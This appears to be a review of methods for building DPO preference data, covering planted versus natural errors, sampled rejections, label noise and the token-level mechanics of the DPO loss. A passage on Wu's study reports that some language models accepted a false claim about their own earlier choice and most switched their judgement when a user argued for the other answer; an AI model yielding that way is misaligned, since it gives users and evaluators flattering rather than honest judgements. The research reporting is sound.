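The errors in the 130,852 medical pairs in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* come from a designer's list of twelve error types. The prompt gave GPT-4o the role of "subtle flaw introducer" and required the flawed output to still seem reasonable at first glance.

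Factual inaccuracy, logical flaws and misinterpretation clearly make an answer wrong. Ambiguity, partial correctness and simplistic reasoning may or may not. The other six types mainly affect presentation: over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail, stylistic issues, grammatical errors and spelling errors. If each type came up equally often, about 65,000 pairs teach the model mainly about presentation, twice as many as contain a clear error of fact or reasoning.

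DPO treats all these pairs alike, because the data records only which answer is better, so a misspelled word counts as much as a false diagnosis. Current models seldom misspell words, so the spelling pairs probably teach them little. The pairs about length may be more useful. Some rejected answers are too long and others too short, so the model can't simply learn to prefer longer or shorter answers.

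DPO on this data raised the average score of MediPhi, the project's clinical model, from 43.0 to 43.4 on twelve clinical benchmarks. It didn't change the average of Phi-3.5, a general model that had the same earlier fine-tuning. The project didn't test the error types separately, so we don't know whether the pairs about style helped, had no effect or weakened the effect of the other pairs.

Ubukata (2026), in *D-CoT*, designed 31 categories of error to teach a small model to reason in an orderly way instead of repeatedly doubting and recalculating its answer. The good answers contain markers for different modes of thinking, such as checking facts or exploring ideas. Some errors involve misusing these markers, for example by leaving them out or exploring ideas before establishing the facts. Others are technical mistakes in otherwise well-structured answers, with names like "Architectural Naivety"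 and "Compliance Hallucination". Still others are errors of safety and judgement, such as sending people near live power lines or playing down a legal risk. The paper names only eight of the 31 categories.

A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote both answers. For the rejected one, it was told to reason like someone competent but misguided and to produce a coherent answer with one fatal flaw. In principle, this teaches the model in training not to mistake good writing for a correct answer. But Qwen3-235B wrote the rejected answer from scratch, following a separate plan, so the two answers can differ in many ways besides the flaw. When the rejected answer has no markers, the model in training can use their absence to tell the two apart, whatever the content. The random draw of 5,181 pairs also leaves only about 170 examples per category.

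Ubukata trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the pairs with ORPO, a method that combines preference training with imitation of the chosen answers and needs no reference model. Accuracy on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 43.0% to 52.9%. Much of this gain came from the model giving usable answers more often, as the share of responses without one fell from 31% to under 4%. When Ubukata gave those responses 25% credit, the expected score from guessing, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 3.7. The model also used less than half as many tokens to reach its answers, so training on the pairs does seem to have made its reasoning more disciplined. Both of Ubukata's benchmarks were academic tests, so they provide little evidence of whether the model learned to avoid the safety errors.

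### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Summarisation researchers faced this question well before current models. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, labelled errors in model-written summaries from two news collections. XSum summaries condense a whole story into one sentence, and 60% of the errors in them were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the article's wording. Only 14% of them had an error, and the models rarely invented anything. Mostly, the models garbled events when they shortened or merged sentences. For example, one summary said that two boys were in critical condition at the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there.

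At the time of Goyal and Durrett's study, scripts for planting errors usually swapped names, numbers and pronouns, or inserted a "not". Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on such errors and on poor paraphrases from a language model. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new planted errors. On real summaries, they were 64% to 77% accurate for CNN/DailyMail and 51% to 54% accurate for XSum, where guessing would give 50%.

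Real errors from a different dataset also helped little. A detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 79% on XSum, but the best detector trained on this data reached only 56% on CNN/DailyMail. An error list drawn from one task may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both involve summarising news.

Cao and Wang (2021) based the bad summaries in *CLIFF* on a log of errors. Two annotators marked mistakes in 600 summaries that two models wrote for the same collections. They found more extrinsic than intrinsic errors in both, which conflicts with Goyal and Durrett's finding for CNN/DailyMail. The two studies used partly different models and the annotators agreed only moderately, so a log of errors can be disputed.

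Several methods in CLIFF imitated errors from the log. More than 55% of the intrinsic errors involved a name, so one method swapped a name in a correct summary for another from the article. To imitate extrinsic errors, Cao and Wang blanked out names or phrases and let a language model fill the gaps. They also had a summarisation model rewrite a correct summary from a chosen point onwards.

The log also showed that models tended to be less confident when they invented a name or number. In one summary, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was right. Cao and Wang used this pattern to find bad examples without planting errors, by selecting whole summaries that the model had written itself and that contained a low-confidence name or number. The models trained on these summaries had the best or joint-best factual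 scores on XSum, but the differences were tiny. BART, for example, scored 33.35 with the low-confidence summaries, between 33.15 and 33.35 with the edited ones, and 33.09 with ordinary training. Cao and Wang used contrastive learning, which separates a model's internal representations of good and bad summaries, so DPO might have given a different result.

#### Evidence from newer models

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared real and planted errors in long descriptions of 1,000 images. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the descriptions and human annotators corrected them, which gave the team a record of real errors and clean texts for planting new ones. Gemini-3-Flash then inserted errors of ten types. GPT-5.2 read the altered descriptions without seeing the images, and the team removed any error it could spot. They repeated this once, so that the remaining errors would be hard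 to find without the image.

The mix of planted errors didn't match the mix of errors the model made. Gemini-3-Pro made one error about the camera and eight about the scene, while the planted set had 92 and 86. The model's errors also depended on the kind of image. It often got positions wrong in film frames and posters, and misread text in screenshots and charts. An even spread of error types is useful in a benchmark that has to test all of them, but in preference training many pairs would cover mistakes the model hardly ever makes.

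The planted errors were also much easier to find. Gemini-3-Pro marked 66% of the wrong words in planted errors but only 10% in its own real errors. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 61% and 9%. Removing the easy planted errors lowered GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines how many errors a model finds with how often it is right, from 0.63 to 0.43, still far above its score of 0.05 on real errors. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the errors arise, since planted errors are local changes to a clean text, while real ones are closely connected to how the model writes. However, the tested models ranked in a similar order on both kinds of error, so planted errors may still be good enough for comparing detectors.

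Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. Metrics had more trouble detecting BUMP's altered summaries than errors written by models, and people had more trouble with OpenAI's inserted bugs than with natural ones. In both projects, people planted the errors, and the natural ones came from much older models. In the image project, a language model planted the errors, and the natural ones came from a much stronger model.

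Cruder methods can produce answers that obviously don't match the question. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that a detector based on similarity of meaning easily caught false answers made by swapping answers between questions, because they were off topic. The detector could not separate ChatGPT's false answers from correct ones, because the false answers stayed on topic. Editing a correct answer can also miss whole kinds of failure. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a project on machine translation, cites a 2023 argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that planted errors differ fundamentally from real translation failures. In some real failures, the system repeats itself or produces text unrelated to the original.

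Even errors of the right types in realistic proportions may not be enough. Wu and colleagues compared the errors from their multiplication script with 100 flawed solutions from each of three small models. For each solution, the script generated 10,000 errors at the step where the model had gone wrong, and these included the model's exact mistake 95% to 99% of the time. They then trained the models on solutions with planted errors, each followed by a statement that there was a mistake and then the correct step.

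The models learned to deal with planted errors but often failed on natural errors, which the same models had made after ordinary fine-tuning. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

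Wu and colleagues suspect that context explains the failure. A model makes errors at particular points in a calculation, while the script chose steps at random. But more elaborate ways of choosing the steps didn't help, so location alone may not be the reason. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to correct an error after it had been made. Preference training tries to make the error less likely, so planted errors might work better there, or fail for other reasons.

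Some evidence suggests that detectors trained on planted errors can also catch people's mistakes. *HalluPeer* (2026), which studies false statements in scientific peer reviews, used a language model to plant errors in reviews and trained detectors on them. One detector found all 20 genuine errors in a separate set of 1,161 reviews. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound material, which would mean about 250 false alarms if the rate applies to whole reviews. The detectors performed almost as well when a different language model had planted the errors, so they hadn't merely learned to recognize one model's errors.

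Natural errors are expensive to label, and *HAD* notes that their distribution is also hard to control. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination tests, describes a compromise in which researchers create conditions that make a model more likely to err but let it make its own mistakes. One dataset withholds the text that the model needs to answer a question, and another uses real user queries that are likely to cause errors. A team making preference pairs could likewise ask a question without the relevant document and pair the model's false answer with one that the document supports. However, a model that has to guess may make different mistakes from one that misreads a document it was given.

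## How are rejected answers sampled from a model, and what goes wrong?

Teams that sample rejected answers from the model don't have to guess which mistakes it makes. They give the model a prompt, draw several answers and score them, then use a high-scoring answer as the chosen one and a low-scoring answer as the rejected one. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. Near 0, the answers are nearly identical. At 0.8, the value used in two of the projects below, they vary enough to be worth comparing.

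When there is no answer key, a reward model can score answers more cheaply than people can. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular version of this procedure that samples about five answers per prompt from the model being trained, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

### Which low-scoring answer to reject

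Drawing more answers per prompt can make the trained model worse, even though the best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose only from 45.2% with five answers per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The win rates are corrected for length because such judges tend to favour longer answers.

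To find out which answers to pair, the team drew 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They then picked the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring answer, and the five closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers and trained four models on each dataset. The table shows the results when the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one.

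| Position of the rejected answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| One above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Two above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
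| No preference training | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |

Rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean gave the best result for all four models. An average answer worked almost as well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the lowest-scoring answer was a close second for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The only choice that consistently failed was rejecting an answer nearly as good as the chosen one.

The highest-and-lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They also argue that very large score gaps leave the loss almost flat, so the model has little left to learn. In their argument, if the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ answers is roughly $2\sigma_r\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for large $n$, so it keeps growing as more answers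 are drawn. However, the argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't use them. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 answers is so unusual that the model would hardly ever repeat it, so learning to avoid it does little for typical answers.

Their practical recipe is to reject the lowest-scoring of five random answers and pick the chosen answer from a larger pool. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the lowest of 200, so the rejected answer tends to fall in the range that worked well. All four models improved as the pool grew from five answers to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the end. But scoring hundreds of answers per prompt takes a lot of computation, and the recipe depends on a good reward model.

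The reward model rates general quality, so an answer rejected for its low score may be correct but curt or badly organised. Someone who wants to teach a model to avoid factual errors can't assume that these pairs contain any.

### Score gaps and absolute quality

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a similar conclusion about gaps using a different scoring system, in which a language model scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Training on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points gave an average benchmark result 1.3 points higher than training on pairs with a one-point gap, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of four or more.

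The quality of the answers mattered more than the size of the gap between them. When gaps were similar, training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. A 9 paired with a 7 is more useful than a 3 paired with a 1. When the team applied its rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, requiring moderate gaps raised the average by 0.5 points and requiring high absolute scores raised it by 1.4.

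The scoring method also affected the results. After DPO, the trained model averaged 43.5 when the scorer had a short instruction to rate one answer at a time. The average was 41.5 when the scorer saw both answers together, and 40.3 when the instruction for that setup also included detailed criteria and asked for explanations. RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, is not enough on its own for choosing a scorer. A specialised reward model scored 94.3 on it and a general language model scored 84.0, but training on the general model's ratings produced a model that was 1.4 points better.

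He and colleagues also found that prompts worked best when different models' answers to them received similar scores. They suggest that such prompts teach finer distinctions than prompts on which some models fail badly. But a scorer is most likely to get fine distinctions wrong.

### Questions that yield no pairs

An answer key removes most doubt about the label, but it can only sort answers into right and wrong. A question yields a pair only if the model gives at least one right answer to choose and at least one wrong answer to reject.

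Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a team draws $k$ independent answers. The chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

where $p^k$ is the chance that all the answers are right and $(1-p)^k$ the chance that all are wrong.

| Chance that one answer is right | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
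| 80% | 67% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The figures are the same if the first column gives the percentage of wrong answers. Sampling therefore produces most pairs from questions that are moderately hard for the model, and produces fewer as the model improves. The low yield is a particular problem for rare but dangerous mistakes. If a model gives ten times the correct drug dose in one of every million answers, a team would need about a million samples to see the error once, whereas an expert or a script could write it immediately.

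*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a model that checks the work of AI agents operating a mobile phone. The model receives screenshots from before and after an action, such as a tap or swipe, and judges whether the action worked and helped with the task. Its response has four parts: what the action required, what it should have changed, an explanation, and a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers had a language model draft labels for 880 actions and corrected them by hand, which gave them an answer key for the verdicts.

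The team drew five responses for each action at a temperature of 0.8. A response could be a chosen answer if its verdict was right, or a rejected answer if it was wrong. They removed duplicate, incomplete and wrongly formatted responses, kept at most two rejected answers per action, and left out actions whose labels were still in dispute. The 880 actions yielded 559 pairs. Since one action could supply two pairs, between 280 and 559 actions contributed, and at least 321 contributed nothing.

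A yes-or-no verdict is also a weak test of a whole response. Suppose a swipe leaves the settings screen unchanged. A model might correctly say that the action failed but explain that the wrong app was open. The response would still qualify as a chosen answer, and DPO would raise the probability of the false explanation along with the correct verdict. A rejected answer could likewise describe the screen accurately and get only the final verdict wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that correct verdicts don't guarantee correct explanations, and they didn't score the explanations separately.

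The final model judged 82.2% of 1,082 test actions correctly, up from 78.4% before the last two training stages, which were reinforcement learning and then DPO on the 559 pairs. The gain therefore can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

Longer answers make lucky guesses less likely. In the dosing example, a model is very unlikely to reach 350 mg by chance, though it could still do so through two errors that cancel out. An expert who corrupts a correct answer avoids this problem if someone has checked the original's reasoning as well as its result.

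### Wrong labels

Most prompts have no answer key, so labelling an answer as chosen or rejected depends on someone's judgement. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked these labels in five public DPO datasets by scoring every answer with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

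UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from 17 models, scored by GPT-4. In some of its pairs, the chosen and rejected answers have the same score. Djuhera and colleagues explain that this can happen when several answers are about equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary. DPO still treats the chosen answer as better, because its loss cannot represent a tie.

UltraFeedback also had a scoring bug. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that correcting the ratings changed which answer was rated best in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting examples by hand, months after the dataset's release.

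The audit's 20% to 30% disagreement rate may not be the share of labels that are wrong, because the independent reward model also makes mistakes, although a second one gave broadly similar results. How the auditors built some pairs could also have caused disagreement. In HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets, more than 1,000 people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The auditors averaged these ratings to make pairs. An average can put a long, complicated answer ahead of a more accurate one, even if every person rated both carefully. Human ranking therefore needs a clear rule for what "better" means, as well as careful annotators.

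The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer disagreements. Its rejected answers are copies of working programs with bugs inserted, presumably by a machine, since the dataset is synthetic. One would expect corrupted rejections to give cleaner labels. But the correct programs also contain explanatory comments that the faulty ones lack, and Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in which the two programs did the same thing and only the comments differed. The reward model may have preferred the comments in some cases, and a model trained on these pairs could learn the same shortcut.

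#### Do people remember what they chose?

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences, using a method from psychology in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option that person rejected. People often fail to notice the swap, an effect called choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

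The workers spotted 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment undermines the idea that a written explanation confirms a label, since people can write a plausible one for the wrong answer. It doesn't show that the workers' original choices were careless, because they made those choices before the swap. About a third of the explanations after a swap matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, which suggests that some workers remembered their reasons without noticing the change. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation tools often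 show both. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Language models aren't a simple replacement for human judges. Wu ran a similar test on 15 models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu stated the model's choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the models switched far more often, with a median of 91% across the 13 that received a clean version of this test. A team that uses a language model as a judge should therefore keep any hint of its own preference out of the prompt.

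#### Which wrong labels do the most damage?

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human-labelled pairs after swapping some of the labels. Random swaps were hard to detect from accuracy on held-out pairs. The smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and 4.5 with 30% reversed. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

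Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, first for the pairs with the clearest difference in quality and, in a separate version, for the closest pairs. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear pairs left most of it intact. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed and 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random.

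Wu suggests that reversed labels did more harm on close pairs because those pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns, even though reversing the label on a clear pair is a much bigger mistake. The experiment was also harsher than ordinary human error, because it reversed the label on every close pair. People who can't tell two answers apart will mislabel about half of such pairs, which adds noise rather than teaching a consistent false rule. The experiment tested reward models, so DPO might respond differently.

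If the finding does carry over, sampling involves a trade-off. He and colleagues got their best results from good answers with moderate gaps in quality between them, but as the gap narrows, labels become less reliable and mistakes may do more harm. Corrupted rejections could avoid this problem in principle, because an expert can make two answers almost identical and still know which is correct.

Bad labels can also spread through sampling when a reward model trained on them picks the chosen and rejected answers for the next dataset. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were randomly swapped, the selections were no better than answers picked at random. But the faulty reward model's own scores rose steadily as the number of answers increased, so a team watching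 only those scores would have thought the selections were improving. The faulty model also favoured longer answers more strongly than the model trained on the original labels did.

### Experts write the better answer

Experts can avoid close comparisons by writing the chosen answer themselves, as they did for most pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Seven specialists worked for about a year on that project's data, which was meant to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions.

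The specialists wrote questions they expected models to handle badly, such as ones that require separating scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement. For each question, they saw answers from three models side by side, including the one the team planned to train. They marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and dropped any question on which no model had failed. For each remaining question, they wrote a better answer from scratch, corrected a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. The unacceptable answers later became the rejected ones.

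This method keeps the main advantage of sampling, which is that the mistakes are ones models actually make. It also works on questions that a model always gets wrong, where sampling alone would produce no good answer to use as the chosen one. Experts only have to judge whether an answer is unacceptable, not which of two similar answers is slightly better. However, the method still gives no pairs for questions that every model answers well, and writing good answers takes a lot of expert time.

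It is uncertain whether the preference pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* improved the model. In a blind comparison on 150 new questions, experts preferred the model fine-tuned on about 2,800 expert answers to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements, and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. After preference training was added, experts preferred the new model to the fine-tuned one in 28.0% of judgements and preferred the fine-tuned one in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pairs came from the same pool of expert answers as the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning may already have taught the model much of what they contained.

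An experiment in *AIR* points to a further risk. In its standard mixture, each pair had one answer from the model in training and one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. This mixture did better than pairs drawn only from the model itself or only from other models. The team then tested two versions on three benchmarks, one in which the chosen answer always came from the model in training and one in which it always came from the other model.

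| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| Model in training | Other models | 23.4 |
| Other models | Model in training | 15.9 |

The same model averaged 16.9 on these benchmarks before any preference training, so the last version made it slightly worse. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise the source of an answer instead of its quality. They add that always rejecting the model's own answers lowers the probability of everything it normally writes.

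Pairing expert-written chosen answers with rejected answers sampled from the model is much the same setup as that failed version. The outside answers in the experiment came from other models, though, so it isn't direct evidence about experts. The normative-frameworks model showed no such collapse, possibly because it had already learned from expert answers during fine-tuning and some of the rejected answers came from other models. Editing a model's answer instead of writing a new one should also make the source harder to recognise, because much of the original wording stays.

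### A weaker model supplies the worse answer

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes pairing a large model's answer, as the preferred one, with a small model's answer, as the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses this method, which requires no experts or scores and yields a pair for every prompt, including those that the model in training always gets right. The labels aren't perfect, but they matched GPT-4o's preferences about as often as the labels in four public datasets matched the reward model used by Djuhera and colleagues.

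The method seems to break two of the rules from *AIR*, because one model is much more capable than the other and each model's answers always get the same label. One possible explanation is that neither answer comes from the model in training, so DPO isn't constantly lowering the probability of that model's own outputs. The gap between individual answers may also be smaller than the gap between the models, since even a very small model can answer many everyday prompts adequately. But a small model's mistakes tend to be cruder, so the pairs may do little to correct the errors that the model in training still makes.

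## What does training learn from each kind of rejected answer?

Training against a mistake the model rarely makes may waste much of the effort, though the comparison can still reinforce the correct answer. Pan and colleagues derived a formula that helps estimate how much of the benefit remains.

### The model with the lowest loss

For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of chosen answers that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the share of rejected answers that are $y$. Pan and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

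$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\propto$ means that the two sides are equal once the right-hand side has been scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. Compared with the reference model, this model favours answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

Two answers, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show why. If a team draws the chosen and rejected answers independently, pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pairs in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's preference probabilities match these proportions, which happens when $e^{\beta[g(a)-g(b)]}$ equals $\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)$ divided by $\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)$. Raising both sides to the power $1/\beta$ gives the formula,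 which doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model of choice used to derive DPO.

The next table uses made-up numbers and $\beta=1$. In this example, the model usually answers the dosing question correctly with 350 mg, often makes its usual mistake of applying a 300 mg limit, and very rarely makes the expert's invented mistake of reading kilograms as pounds. The chosen answers are 90% correct, and each mistake makes up 5% of them to allow for bad labels.

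| Answer | Reference model | After rejecting mostly the usual mistake (5%, 90%, 5%) | After rejecting mostly the invented mistake (5%, 5%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Usual mistake | 38% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Invented mistake | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

In both datasets, the correct answer is 18 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. When most rejections contain the usual mistake, that mistake is 18 times as common among the rejected answers as among the chosen ones, so training multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the usual mistake by 18 × 18 = 324. When most rejections contain the invented mistake, the usual mistake is equally common among chosen and rejected answers, so training multiplies those odds by only 18. Rejections with the invented mistake still help a good deal, but they leave the usual mistake about 17 times as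 common as it would be if most rejections contained it.

These numbers aren't a forecast. At the more typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so the factor of 18 becomes about 3.6 trillion, and real training stops long before it reaches such a model.

Corrupted rejections also break the assumption that the two answers are drawn independently, because each is paired with the answer it was made from. In the illustration, the 18-fold improvement depends on the usual mistake appearing in a few pairs. If every pair sets a correct answer against an invented mistake, the usual mistake never appears in the data. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model that adjusts each answer separately, a training step doesn't change the probability of an answer that isn't in the data. They use this to argue that the data must include good answers, but the same reasoning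 applies to mistakes.

Training a real model on one answer also affects how likely it is to give others, so training it not to confuse kilograms with pounds may also make it less likely to invent dose limits. We can't tell from the formula whether this will happen, and the earlier evidence that inserted errors differ from natural ones is a reason not to assume it will.

### How much does the quality of the rejected answer matter?

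Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They collected existing answers to prompts from two public datasets, added some from Mistral models, and used a reward model to rank five answers per prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different pairings. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback, with 41,633 prompts. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

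| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |

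Changing the rejected answer moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the largest changes were 1.7 and 5.7 points, respectively. The rejected answer mattered more on TruthfulQA, where using low-scoring rejected answers instead of the worst ones lowered the score by 3.6 points.

A worse rejected answer also widens the gap between it and the chosen answer, so the team tested the effect of the gap alone by keeping the chosen answers fixed. Narrowing the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 on the reward model's scale lowered the AlpacaEval score from 33.0 to 31.6. In another dataset, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap about constant raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

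Pan and colleagues tested complete answers that differed in general quality. None was a correct answer with an error put into it, and the experiment didn't vary which mistake a rejected answer contained. The results therefore may not apply to answers that experts corrupt. If the results did apply to every kind of rejected answer, paying experts to design rejected answers would be hard to justify, and the money would be better spent on the chosen ones. In the dosing illustration, both kinds of rejected answer are wrong and a scorer might rate them equally, yet one is much more useful than the other.

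#### When sampled rejections add almost nothing

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt some sampled rejections. Pan and colleagues consider training with a fixed set of good chosen answers and a new rejected answer sampled from the model at every step. They show that when $\beta$ is small, DPO does nearly the same thing as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, apart from a term that keeps the model near the reference model. The updates against the rejected answers cancel out on average, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1 and so it can't lower the probability of everything it writes.

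In a direct comparison on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 79.7 on GSM8K, while continued fine-tuning scored 35.8 and 79.5. The scores were even closer on Open Assistant 2.

However, the cancellation happens only if the team rejects every sample, right or wrong. If the team uses an answer key to reject only the wrong samples, the average push lowers the total probability of wrong answers, as intended. The result therefore supports checking sampled answers before rejecting them, but it doesn't count against sampling itself.

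### Inside a nearly identical pair

A small planted error makes a very different pair from two separately written answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The language model's corrupted answer to the dosing question has "5 × 70 = 375, so give 375 mg" where the original has 350. Up to the equals sign, the two answers have the same tokens in the same context, so their terms cancel when DPO subtracts one gain from the other, and the training signal starts at the first wrong number.

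The words after the error don't cancel in the DPO loss, even when both answers share them. The phrase "so give" follows 350 in one answer and 375 in the other, so the model can assign it different probabilities. DPO therefore raises the probability of "so give" after the right number and lowers it after the wrong one, although nothing is wrong with the phrase.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model to work out how one training step changes the probability of each token in the chosen answer. They considered the case where the chosen and rejected answers differ in one token in the middle. The probabilities of the tokens before it stay the same, the probability of the correct token rises, and the probability of every shared token after it falls. A longer shared ending therefore means a larger total fall.

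The probability of the shared tokens falls because training pushes harder on tokens the model finds less likely, in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.7 after the wrong one. The chosen answer then pushes "so" up with a strength of 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.3. In the simplified model both pushes act on the same adjustable numbers, so the net effect is downward. The analysis assumes that the shared tokens are at least as probable in the correct answer as in the wrong one. That is plausible when an error makes the rest of the text less predictable, but it needn't hold for every error.

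The team checked the prediction by training GPT-2 small, a very small model, to label tweets as positive or negative. Training made the chosen answer more probable when the whole answer was one word, such as "Positive". It made the chosen answer less probable when the answer was "Positive sentiment", and lowered the probability further when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". Anyone who plants errors in correct answers could perhaps limit this drop by putting the errors near the end, or by cutting both answers off soon after the error. But many real mistakes come early and affect everything that follows, as when the expert in the dosing example misread the patient's weight.

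### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

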